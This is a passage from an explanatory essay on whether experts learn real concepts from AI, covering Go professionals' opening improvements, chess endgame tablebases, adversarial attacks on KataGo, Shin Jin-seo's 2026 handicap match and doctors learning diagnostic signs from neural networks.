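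The improvement in moves 21–50 is the best remaining evidence that the gains are more than memorised openings. Four short joseki, of about eight moves each, would end before the later part of that stretch, though some joseki run much longer and players often return to a corner they have left. Players must also choose between sequences. KataGo evaluates a move on the whole board, so a joseki that is correct in its corner still loses win rate if it builds a wall facing the wrong way. A player who only knew more sequences would sometimes pick the wrong one. Vazquez Nuñez would answer that the corners barely affect one another at that stage, so a poor choice loses little win rate. Nobody seems to have measured how much win rate such choices lose.

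Shin and colleagues claimed only that memory "cannot be the sole explanation" for the improvement. That may well be true, but their tests do not establish it, and they do not estimate how much of the improvement remains after accounting for memorised corner moves.

### The same few corners

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines corner play directly, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defines a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. It includes only the first corner the players contested in each game, because stones there influence play in the others.

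The change after the first strong public engine was abrupt. The pattern that became the most common rose from about 0% of play to 18.7%. The four most common patterns of each year had together made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, then rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also computed the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, which economists use to measure market concentration, and found that it rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by each figure gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce it, so in effect the choice narrowed from about 200 patterns to about 20.

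The strongest players changed their choice of patterns most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of players began that year and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth began, up from 4% and 2.5% in 2003. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the strongest players understood the new patterns. They argue that because engines don't explain their moves, it takes a very skilled player to see why a new pattern is good and work out how to continue after it.

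That could be so, but copying would produce the same figures. Thousands of players who memorise answers from similar engines will play similar corners. Top players may study for longer, remember more or have more to lose from an inferior opening. They also meet other top players more often, and both players have to know a corner pattern for it to be played out. Players who can't see why the engine's top-rated pattern works have good reason to stick to it, whereas those who can might even vary more, because many early moves are about equally good.

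Players can also converge without an engine. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) mapped the first 50 moves of games from four centuries. During the internet era, professionals explored no major new region of the map, abandoned some old ones and concentrated in certain clusters. They were evidently learning from one another. Some players who took up the new corner patterns may likewise have learned them from a rival's games.

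Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later parts of the game, which they cannot prepare with an engine. This favours memory as the explanation, because the extra thinking time could improve moves 21–50 without any new concept. The extra time also makes the lack of progress in the middle game more surprising.

### Why the gains come early

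The gains fade somewhere between moves 50 and 100, but it isn't clear exactly where. Vazquez Nuñez puts the limit at move 60. In 2021, Shin's group found gains up to about move 100, but in 2023 it reported them only up to move 50.

The lack of gains afterwards may partly reflect how they were measured. A mistake lowers the win rate less in a lopsided game, as Vazquez Nuñez also points out, and better openings may have made games less lopsided. In the earlier model, the win rate is Φ(L/σ). If σ is 6 points in the middle game, a one-point mistake by a player who is 6 points ahead lowers their win rate from 84.1% to 79.8%, a loss of 4.4 percentage points. In a level game, the same mistake lowers it by 6.6 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found that the new corner patterns leave the two sides better balanced than the old ones did. If professionals now reach the middle game with closer scores,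 their mistakes there could be getting smaller in points while the average loss of win rate stays the same.

Even so, most of the improvement probably does come early in the game, and memory is only one possible reason. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in the first version of their study of professionals' moves, point to uncertainty as another. Early in the game, nobody can calculate how a move will affect the result, so players used to rely on tradition and taste. An engine's evaluation is most useful at this stage because players have the least to base their own judgement on. Near the end, professionals can count the score and read out many of the variations, so they need an engine less.

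This explanation is plausible for the last stage of the game but less so for the middle, where the fighting is also full of uncertainty. Cerioli and colleagues found that today's professionals make far more large errors after move 80 than before move 40, so they still have plenty to learn. Odd opening moves that nobody studies could help distinguish this explanation from memorisation, because they lead to positions that are uncertain but unfamiliar. Players should handle these positions better than their predecessors did if the engine has improved their judgement, but no better if it has only given them sequences.

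Another possibility is that the lessons players can most easily learn from the engine concern the opening. A player can reuse the judgement that a particular exchange in the corner is worth less than people thought. A brilliant middle-game move may depend on 30 moves of calculation that apply to only one board, which leaves the player nothing to reuse. If so, professionals could have learned real concepts that apply only in the first 50 moves or so. Boris's idea about the pawn on h6 has limits too. To distinguish such a concept from memorised openings, a researcher would need to test professionals on opening positions that are new in every corner.

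The middle game seems to have changed in character, though perhaps not in quality. Cerioli and colleagues measured how much the parts of a Go board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each area, added a stone at a random point, and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. From these links they computed a single number for the board, called strategic tension. When it is high, a move in one area can affect the fate of several others. Professionals have sustained more tension since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, in both the opening and the middle game.

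Tension across the whole board began rising around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the rise is not clear evidence that players learned a broader lesson from AI, even though such tension cannot be memorised. The new corner patterns may also lead to more entangled positions whether or not players want them. More tension is also not the same as better play, and Cerioli and colleagues counted errors only for professionals from 2016 onwards, so we cannot tell from their figures whether these players handle such positions better than the previous generation would have.

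### What professionals said in 2026

Professionals train every day by replicating the moves that engines suggest, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. In *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, a feature for MIT Technology Review ten years after AlphaGo's match, Michelle Kim (2026) quotes the retired Lee Sedol, who learned Go as an art: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Kim that even the top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

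Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, lost the first game of a handicap match with KataGo in July 2026. He said afterwards that he had copied the engine's way of opening and been drawn into fierce fighting (PaPoo, *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*, 2026). Vazquez Nuñez would expect this weakness, in which a memorised opening leads a player into a middle game that only the engine can handle.

Other testimony suggests that players have learned more than answers. One leading player told Kim that she doesn't understand all of the engine's moves, and that studying them is less about reasoning through each one than about "developing a gut feeling—an intuition". This resembles the chick sexers' skill, and Nam may be right that nobody has deduced the principles even if some players already act on them. But a large stock of memorised shapes might also feel like intuition. Despite the criticism,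 Vazquez Nuñez knows individual players who have clearly learned from AI, and is trying to find out what they do differently.

Digital Watch also reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the engine's choice just over 37% of the time, slightly below the 40% for all professionals since 1950 in Shin and colleagues' data. The two figures may cover different stretches of the game and come from different engine settings, so they can't be used to compare playing strength. They do show that an agreement rate is weak evidence about copying. The records support only the narrower claim that professionals have become much more alike in the corners, not the claim by Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, that creativity is gone from the game.

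### An analysis that could settle it

Existing game records could answer most of this question. A researcher would first have to define a move's novelty by the position in its corner of the board. For every move, a program would take the stones in that corner, allow for rotations, reflections and swapped colours, and search for the same local sequence in all earlier games. It would also search a library of play by the engine versions that professionals could have used by that date. The library should include every move that an engine rated within, say, half a point of its top choice, since players remember those too. The program would then classify each move as locally known or locally new.

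The engine should grade the moves in points, and only in games that are still undecided, to avoid the trouble with win rate. The researcher could then divide the improvement into three parts:

gain = s_k · (fall in loss on known moves) + s_n · (fall in loss on new moves) + (rise in the share of known moves) · (ℓ_n − ℓ_k)

Here s_k and s_n are the shares of locally known and locally new moves, and ℓ_k and ℓ_n are the average losses on them, each averaged over the periods before and after the engines. The last part is the benefit of meeting familiar positions more often.

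Suppose, using invented numbers, that known moves rose from 60% to 70% of all moves and their average loss fell from 0.6 points to 0.3. If the average loss on new moves fell only from 0.9 to 0.85, the total gain would be 0.255 points a move, and new moves would account for 7% of it. Vazquez Nuñez would then be essentially right. If the loss on new moves instead fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the total gain would be 0.33 points a move, and new moves would account for about a third of it. Players would then have learned something that applies beyond the sequences they studied.

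Thinking time could still explain part of an improvement on new moves. If the game records include clock times, the researcher should compare moves from before and after the engines appeared on which players spent about the same time. The military-service comparison would also help.

The records must also contain thousands of natural lures, boards on which a fashionable and usually correct corner pattern loses a point or more because of stones elsewhere. Professionals before the engines had their own fashionable patterns and must sometimes have played them on the wrong board. If today's players make this mistake as often as their predecessors did, they have replaced one set of memorised sequences with a better one. But if they reject the pattern more often on such boards and choose a good alternative, they have learned when it works.

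## How have experts done against the machine without its help?

Two professionals playing each other may both have studied the same engine sequences, so they can play many moves from memory. An engine leaves those sequences whenever it rates another move higher, and the expert then has nothing to consult. A game against an engine therefore tests the expert's unaided play, but only crudely, because it gives a single result for a hundred or more choices and the expert can win by understanding either the game or the opponent.

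### Chess endings with exact answers

For chess endings with few pieces, programmers have computed the right answer in every position. An endgame tablebase is a database that stores, for each arrangement of the pieces, the result with best play and usually the number of moves needed to reach it. A program builds it backwards. It starts from the positions in which the stronger side has already reached its goal, such as checkmate or the capture of a piece, and gives them the number 0. It then works out the number *d* for every other won position:

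stronger side to move: d = 1 + the smallest d it can reach

weaker side to move: d = the largest d it can reach

When the program can find no more wins, the stronger side cannot win any of the remaining positions. A correctly built tablebase is never wrong, unlike an engine's evaluation, which is an estimate.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built such a database for queen against rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a fairly routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, took the queen against Thompson's database, from a position where perfect play would win the rook or give checkmate in 31 moves. In chess a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time. The database had defended in ways human players would not, often moving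 the rook far from its king although textbooks advised keeping them together.

Browne studied the ending and tried again a few weeks later from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one allowed.

He can't have done this by recall alone. There are about 15 million ways to place the four pieces, and a defender with perfect information can choose a line he hasn't studied. What he learned must have applied to unfamiliar positions, so it was a concept. But the improvement may have been small. Against perfect defence, the number of moves a player wastes is the number played, plus any still needed when the game stops, minus the number needed at the start. When Browne gave up the first game he still needed at least six moves, so he had wasted at least 45 + 6 − 31 = 20. If the second position also required 31 moves, he wasted 19 in that game. He may therefore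 have wasted only one move fewer the second time, or many fewer if he was far from winning when he stopped the first game. Some of the gain may also have come from the practice of playing the first game rather than from the study afterwards.

John Roycroft, a specialist in chess endings who founded *EG*, a magazine about composed endgame studies, attempted a harder task. In 1983 Thompson computed the ending of two bishops against a knight. Chess players had believed for more than a century that the defender could often draw this ending by setting up a small fortress near a corner, which Kling and Horwitz had published in 1851. The database showed that the bishops can break the fortress and generally win, though this can take up to 66 moves.

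The AI researcher Donald Michie wanted to know whether a human expert could turn such a database into knowledge. He had Roycroft study the ending from the database's play and then try to win it against the database's defence. Roycroft did not learn to win it reliably.

Roycroft had plenty of ability and correct answers, but he seems to have struggled because the database provides only answers. In a 66-move win there may be long stretches where a person can see no purpose in the right move, and the database gives a distance for each move without showing what the moves have in common. The five pieces can be placed in about 230 million ways, so an expert needs a shorter description of how to win. Browne already had a method for queen against rook and needed to repair it where it failed, whereas Roycroft had to build most of a method from nothing because earlier experts had thought the win did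 not exist. Two players are too few to establish that this difference was the reason, but if it was, experts will learn most easily from a machine when it corrects a few details of what they already believe.

### A weakness in KataGo

No comparable database exists for Go on a full-sized board, so a Go engine can be wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called the adversary, to find where KataGo goes wrong. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for beating it. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

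The adversary's plan starts with getting a small group of stones to survive inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe long after it is in danger, doesn't play a move to rescue it, and loses all of it at once. A competent human would usually see the danger in time.

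Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, learned the plan by going through the adversary's games. He then played without computer help, and the Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. He also beat Leela Zero, a program the adversary had not trained against.

This is some of the best evidence that a person has learned a concept from an AI. Each game went differently, so Pelrine could not replay moves from memory, and he had no AI to help him. He had to judge for himself when the ring was closed, when KataGo could still save it and how long he could wait. He very likely got the idea from the adversary, because professionals had used these engines for years without exploiting this weakness, and he started winning after he had studied the adversary's games.

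But the program he learned from plays Go badly. It loses to human amateurs, who don't share KataGo's blind spot and defend the ring. Pelrine's concept is narrow in the same way. Like Clara's discovery about locked positions, it is mostly knowledge about a kind of machine. It works in new games, on new parts of the board and against a second engine, but a good human opponent would defeat it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others: alternating between training attackers and training defenders, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which used another version of the ring.

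In an August 2026 conversation with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher and streamer Nate Morse similarly said he thought the best-known attack no longer worked but that KataGo probably misjudged many other patterns. The ring became famous partly because people could understand it, and the remaining errors may not be as simple. Pelrine's success shows that an expert can learn a machine's idea from its games when the idea can be explained in a few sentences, which may not be possible for Roycroft's ending.

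### Shin Jin-seo's three games

Pelrine won by avoiding normal Go. Shin Jin-seo played a more ordinary match against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, losing the first game and winning the next two.

The terms favoured Shin. He played Black and began with two stones on the board, which Morse values at about 18 points. White received only half a point in compensation for moving later. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move, and was not allowed to calculate while Shin was thinking.

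In the first game, KataGo played a move Shin had not prepared for on move 3, approaching a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that all his preparation was gone within two moves and that he had felt like asking for a restart. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle game and hold on from there.

This game only partly fits Anna's problem, in which an opponent refuses to follow a memorised line. According to the newspaper, Shin made no outright mistake in the opening, although his lead shrank, and a slight slip at move 90 was decisive. After that he had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and failed. Morse adds that Shin took the strange third move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and so defended too much. If so, a mistaken theory about his opponent contributed to his loss. Shin also blamed himself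 for copying the engine's style of opening. The loss therefore has at least three possible causes, and they can't be separated from one game alone.

The second game contains the match's clearest example of recall. Shin steered into a joseki called the flying knife, a long fight that fills most of a corner. Yangcheng Evening News said he chose it to leave KataGo less open board on which to catch up. Even well-prepared professionals make mistakes in this joseki, but Morse told Lantz that Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's own answers at home. KataGo's program does not account for what a human opponent might have memorised, so it treated the corner as a place where Black was likely to go wrong.

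KataGo supplied the moves of the flying knife, but Shin chose to play it for reasons that are not part of the engine's calculations. He knew the sequence by heart, and a full board suits a player who is ahead and expects to lose ground wherever there is room to fight. The Financial News column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026) reports that he had prepared the strategy for more than a month.

Shin could not rely on memory for much longer. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said that at one point he thought he was going to lose before he calmed down and found the right move. He won by 4.5 points. Morse considers it unprecedented for a human to survive such a fight against a top engine, even with this handicap. Records of professional games also show little or no improvement in the middle game since AI. But top professionals were already good at calculating before they had engines,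 and the game doesn't show whether Shin survived because of something he learned from KataGo or because he is exceptionally good at fighting.

### Giving up points on purpose

Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, describes the third game as a contest over territory without a major middle-game fight, as Shin had planned. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a large area from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into points. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, according to Cheon Byeong-hyeok's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

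Shin had started about 18.5 points ahead, so he lost only about seven points of his lead over the whole game. Morse thinks Shin gave up many of those points deliberately, accepting a slightly worse result in one place to leave fewer complications for later.

A move like this looks like a mistake when an engine grades it. The earlier model of win rate shows why it can still be right. That model assumed two players of equal strength. Against a stronger opponent, Shin must also expect to lose points over the rest of the game. If L is his lead, m the number of points he expects to lose from here on and σ the typical error in that forecast, then

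chance of winning = Φ((L − m) / σ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he leads by 18 points in a complicated position where he expects to lose 14 more, and σ is 6. His chance of winning is Φ(4/6), or about 75%. A simplifying move loses three points immediately, but he then expects to lose only eight more, and σ falls to 4. His chance is now Φ(7/4), or about 96%. The move is a three-point error by KataGo's estimate of the score, but it reduces his risk of losing from about 25% to about 4%.

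Simplifying when ahead is ancient advice in Go, and experts are unlikely to have learned it from KataGo. An engine has much less need to simplify, because it handles complications better than its opponent does. This skill does not fit the earlier sections' categories of recall, concept and reliance, which all describe something that passes from the AI to the expert. It is better described as independent judgement, a choice made on grounds that the AI did not supply.

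Shin may still have needed something from KataGo to do this well, because a player can't safely give up three points without knowing that the move loses three and not eight. Morse points out that Go players value KataGo as a teacher partly because it estimates the score in points. Years of checking those estimates could have sharpened Shin's sense of what a position is worth. He would then have learned a concept from the AI and used it in a way the AI never demonstrated. This is plausible, but nobody tested Shin's estimates before and after he began to study with engines.

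The match is good evidence that the human player relied on recall in one corner of the second game, and on independent judgement in choosing that corner and throughout the third game. It is only suggestive evidence that the player had learned a concept.

### How much the wins are worth

KataGo gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, according to Guancha's report. That figure applies only if Black plays as well as KataGo, and is far too high for a human. The results of FineArt, a Chinese engine, against professionals are a better guide. Morse says that it wins about 90% of the casual online games in which it gives them two stones.

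If Shin had also had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would have won at least two out of three about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance, he would have done so about 22% of the time. The match is fairly strong evidence that he did better than professionals usually do in those casual games, but his true winning rate is still very uncertain. The comparison is also unfair to the other professionals, who play FineArt at a minute a move, whereas Shin had five hours.

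KataGo was also weaker than it could have been. Besides the ban on calculating during Shin's turns, Morse says the organisers had switched off its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. KataGo's developers created this mode by having copies of the engine play each other with unequal amounts of search, so that the copy with more search learned which moves cause trouble for an opponent that searches less. Morse thinks the mode might have been enough to change the outcome of the fight in the second game. The odd third move of the first game looked like a product of handicap mode, and Morse finds it very hard to explain with the mode off. The sponsors have talked of strengthening KataGo's settings for a match next year.

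Neither Morse, who raises the idea, nor Shin believes that the margin of 11.5 points means Shin might have kept an even game close. The argument is that he lost only seven points in the whole game, and White normally gets about seven points for moving second. One problem is that seven points is a net figure. The score would be the same if Shin's moves had lost 15 points and KataGo's had lost eight, and an engine that is far behind may choose moves that lose points in the hope of complications. In Kim Eun-young's interview for the Busan Ilbo, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026), Shin said that he did not think of himself as having beaten the AI and that even games were still too hard for any human, but that he had gained confidence that the gap could be narrowed.

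### Correcting the engine

Shin also told Kim that AI is something to understand, not to imitate. His commentaries on his own world championship games contain a more testable sign of understanding. According to Morse, Shin sometimes names the move KataGo recommends, says he believes it is a mistake, and gives the move he considers correct.

Neither Anna nor Clara would do this, because Anna's stored answer is the engine's answer and Clara has no grounds for preferring another. An expert who corrects the engine and turns out to be right must have some way of judging the position other than trusting the engine. Shin seems to regard this as the point of studying with AI. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes his book on the aim of looking for "an answer beyond the answer".

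Disagreeing with an engine is not evidence of understanding unless the expert turns out to be right often enough, since anybody can disagree and most such objections are wrong. A researcher would need to collect many of an expert's objections and check each one with a much longer search than the engine used at first. The objections could be evidence of understanding even if most of them were wrong. Suppose the longer search overturns 3% of KataGo's quick first choices in general, but 12 of the 40 that Shin objects to. He would be finding errors at ten times the ordinary rate, which is hard to do without understanding something about the positions.

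A longer search with the same network can repeat the network's mistakes, as it did with the rings, and would then reject a correct objection. Also checking with a different engine or a later version of KataGo would help. The developers train KataGo on positions it has misplayed, so if a later version switches to the expert's move, that is some evidence that the expert was right.

The other gap is that the expert's objection may itself come from a machine. Professionals analyse their games at home, and a player who runs KataGo for an hour may see its preferred move change. A player who then reports the new move as a correction is only recalling the result of a slower, better analysis. Shin gave his examples in commentaries after the games, when he could already have checked them. To rule this out, the expert would have to write down the objection and the better move before any engine had analysed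 the position at length. Nobody appears to have done this with Shin, although his published commentaries would be a good place to look for candidates.

An expert can also learn to spot an engine's errors without learning much about the game. Pelrine could say confidently and correctly that KataGo was wrong about a ring of stones, but his knowledge covered one type of position. Corrections are better evidence of a broad understanding of Go when they come from many types of position and the expert can explain what the engine's move fails to address. As in the tests with planted wrong advice, the expert must also accept the engine's good moves.

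## Have doctors learned diagnostic signs from AI that they can use alone?

Go professionals mostly have to work out for themselves the ideas behind an engine's moves. In medicine, researchers have sometimes done this work and then taught doctors the result. A tissue sample or a patient's later history can also show whether a doctor was right without any AI, whereas Go moves are judged by an engine's evaluation.

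### From a model's prediction to a doctor's sign

The models here are neural networks that learn from thousands of medical images, each with a known outcome such as a diagnosis or a date of death. Nobody tells the network which features of an image matter. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) outlines a route from such a network to a sign that doctors can use. In general terms it has four steps:

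1. Researchers train the network to predict the outcome.
2. They look for what drives its predictions, for example by mapping the parts of an image that influence it most.
3. They give the feature a name or collect examples of it, and check that it really goes with the outcome.
4. They train doctors to recognise it and test them on new cases without the network.

A network may combine hundreds of faint cues, while doctors learn only the one that somebody managed to describe. That cue may also reflect how the images were made rather than the disease. For example, if surgeons tend to draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a network can learn to rely on the ink.

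### Tumour cells next to fat

Google researchers trained a network to predict colon cancer patients' survival from images of tumour tissue, then sorted small patches of those images into groups by appearance. The groups accounted for 73–80% of the variation in the network's risk scores. The patches most strongly associated with high risk showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat, and these cells no longer looked much like normal bowel cells. The researchers named this pattern the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

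*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, could use the sign. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years' experience studied and discussed example patches, then practised on archived cases from their own hospital. Each then examined the tumours of 258 patients on glass slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

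They found widespread TAF in 63 patients. After four years, 46% of these patients were alive, compared with 69% of the other 195. Adjusted for cancer stage, the death rate of patients with widespread TAF was 1.87 times that of patients without TAF (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients with TAF in only one or several places died at about the same rate as patients with none. A pathologist who had learned only that tumour cells beside fat are a bad sign would therefore have wrongly flagged 57 of the 120 patients with any TAF.

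The two pathologists agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90% of cases. They would have agreed on many cases by chance, so researchers usually report

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each pathologist had called a random fifth of the cases widespread, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. With that baseline, the study's κ of 0.69 corresponds to 90% agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides for tumour invasion of small vessels, a sign pathologists have long looked for.

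The pathologists could not have got these results by remembering the patches they had studied or by relying on the network. They learned the sign mainly from small patches but had to find it on whole slides, which made the test harder to pass from memory. The study shows that they could find the sign and that it predicts death, but not that their forecasts improved, because nobody measured how well they could predict survival before the lesson or compared them with pathologists who had not had it. They settled their disagreements together before the survival analysis, so it tested their joint judgments rather than each pathologist's own. Both were authors of the study, and nobody tested them again months later.

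The pathologists could not have explained why the sign is dangerous, because its biology is still unclear. In terms of Hills's list, they know *p*, that the sign is dangerous, without knowing *q*, the reason. Unlike Clara, they don't have to take *p* on the AI's authority, because the deaths of these patients support it.

Pathologists had also noticed the same thing without AI. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction* (2024) compares TAF with SARIFA, a sign in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. It describes them as independent discoveries with striking similarities. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also reports substantial overlap, although all the studies it pools used old cases. This agreement makes it more likely that the sign is real and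 that pathologists could have found it without AI. The original discovery paper, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, had already noted that TAF resembled irregular growth at a tumour's edge, which pathologists knew about.

Nobody compared the pathologists' scores with the network's on the same 258 patients, so it is also unclear how much of the network's accuracy the pathologists kept. They probably lost some, because other groups of patches also predicted survival. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), an analysis of over 4,000 patients, found that high risk scores from such networks were associated with direct contact between tumour and fat, but also with familiar warning signs such as dead tissue and spread to the lymph nodes. Much of what these networks use may therefore be signs that pathologists already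 looked for.

### The skin around the lesion

A network can also draw attention to something that doctors know but overlook. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They had found in earlier work that AI did better than people partly because people misdiagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of abnormal, sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer.

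Tschandl and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network's answers. When it diagnosed a keratosis, the surrounding skin had 48% as much influence per pixel as the lesion itself, compared with 32% for other diagnoses. The heat maps didn't show which feature of the skin mattered, so the researchers used medical knowledge to explain the result. Long exposure to the sun causes these keratoses, so the skin around them is always damaged too. The researchers suspected that doctors miss this damage because they concentrate on the lesion. Without the link to sun damage, the researchers would have had little reason to think the surrounding skin was a better clue than ink marks.

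The researchers tested the clue, sun damage around keratoses, on 189 fourth-year medical students who had not learned to detect skin cancer. After a 30-minute lecture, the students diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer then told them to look for the clue, and they diagnosed the same images again. Their accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on the six images of keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% on all 25 images.

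The totals suggest that the students did not simply answer "keratosis" more often after hearing a tip about it. On average, each student got about 0.9 more keratosis images right and about one more image right overall, so their total score on the other 19 images did not fall. Any of those 19 lesions that lay on sun-damaged skin could easily have been mistaken for keratoses, but the researchers did not analyse them separately.

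The study is a weak test of transfer. The students saw the same images twice within one session, and no control group took a second look without the clue. The students couldn't consult the network, so reliance on it can't explain their improvement, but reconsidering the images might explain part of it. Practising dermatologists might also have gained less than students did. Even with the clue, the students did not come near the network's accuracy. The network correctly diagnosed about 80% of a larger set of similar images, although the different mix of cases makes the comparison rough.

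### A man's retina or a woman's

A task that doctors cannot do is a good place to look for signs they did not know. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. When *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* described one such network in 2021, clinicians knew of no distinct difference between men's and women's retinas. The ability has little medical use, since doctors normally know a patient's sex, but it suits this question because doctors who are taught the task start with almost no knowledge of how to do it.

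Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network and used its behaviour to generate hypotheses. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also used the network to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc.

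They wrote down 14 measurable differences from these pictures, such as "the vessels have more branches in men". Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those also held up in a further 400. Men's vessels were longer, with more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around men's optic discs was darker. The first check had greatly exaggerated the differences. The gap in the number of junctions shrank from 0.98 standard deviations in the first check to 0.30 in the second.

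Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images then took a test with 100 pairs of photographs, choosing the man's eye in each pair. Next came about 15 minutes of training, with a presentation of the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Finally, they took a 100-pair test again, without feedback or AI:

| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
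| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing study, in which novices also improved quickly once someone had identified what to look for.

The results can also show roughly how much the five signs could have taught. If men and women differ on a measurement by *d* standard deviations, someone who picks the higher value in each pair will be right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for win rates. With *d* = 0.30, the best single sign gives 58%. If all five signs were independent, they would combine into

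d = √(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

which gives 65%. The signs are not independent, because longer vessels tend to have more branches, so the true figure is probably lower. Yet the participants reached 66%. They may have judged the vessels better than the measuring software did, or the test pairs may have been easier than average. They may also have picked up something else from the practice pairs, as chick sexers do from live birds. A group that practised with feedback but never heard about the signs would have helped to separate these possibilities.

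People's accuracy on pairs can also be compared with the usual score for such networks, the AUC, which is the probability that a network rates a random man's photograph as more male than a random woman's. Delavari and colleagues' network scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. People therefore matched or nearly matched the network they learned from, but it scored well below the best network, which was trained on about 1.8 million images and scored 0.97. The ophthalmologists beat guessing by about a third as much as the best network did, though on different photographs.

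Nobody has explained where the rest of that advantage comes from. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the features behind the best networks' predictions remain hard to identify, much like the reasons for an engine's moves in chess and Go. Delavari and colleagues cite earlier researchers who measured about 40 retinal features and reached 77.9% accuracy by combining the useful ones. Those measurable signs did better than the five in the lesson, but still far worse than the best networks.

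This is the clearest of the three cases of people learning signs they did not know before. But the final test came right after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The researchers also left out images of diseased eyes. Disease can change the vessels, and the test did not show whether people would know when to stop trusting the signs.

### Newer trials and older signs

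Trials from 2025 and 2026 have better controls, but they mostly use AI to teach signs already in textbooks. They measure what learners gain from AI, whereas the colonoscopy studies test whether experienced doctors lose skill that shows once AI is withdrawn.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. All attended a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, then judged 30 other scans as cancerous or benign. In some workshops, an AI outlined the suspicious lump, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as size and density. In the first experiment, trainees from these workshops scored 71.0% when judging the scans without AI, against 67.8% for trainees who had never had it, a difference of about one scan in 30.

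The second experiment found larger gains. Trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it scored 87.7% on the remaining 15, compared with 77.8% for those who worked alone throughout. Another group, whose workshop had shown only the outline and the probability, not the measurements, scored 82.4%. These trainees evidently learned something they could use on new scans from examples that gave an answer but no reason.

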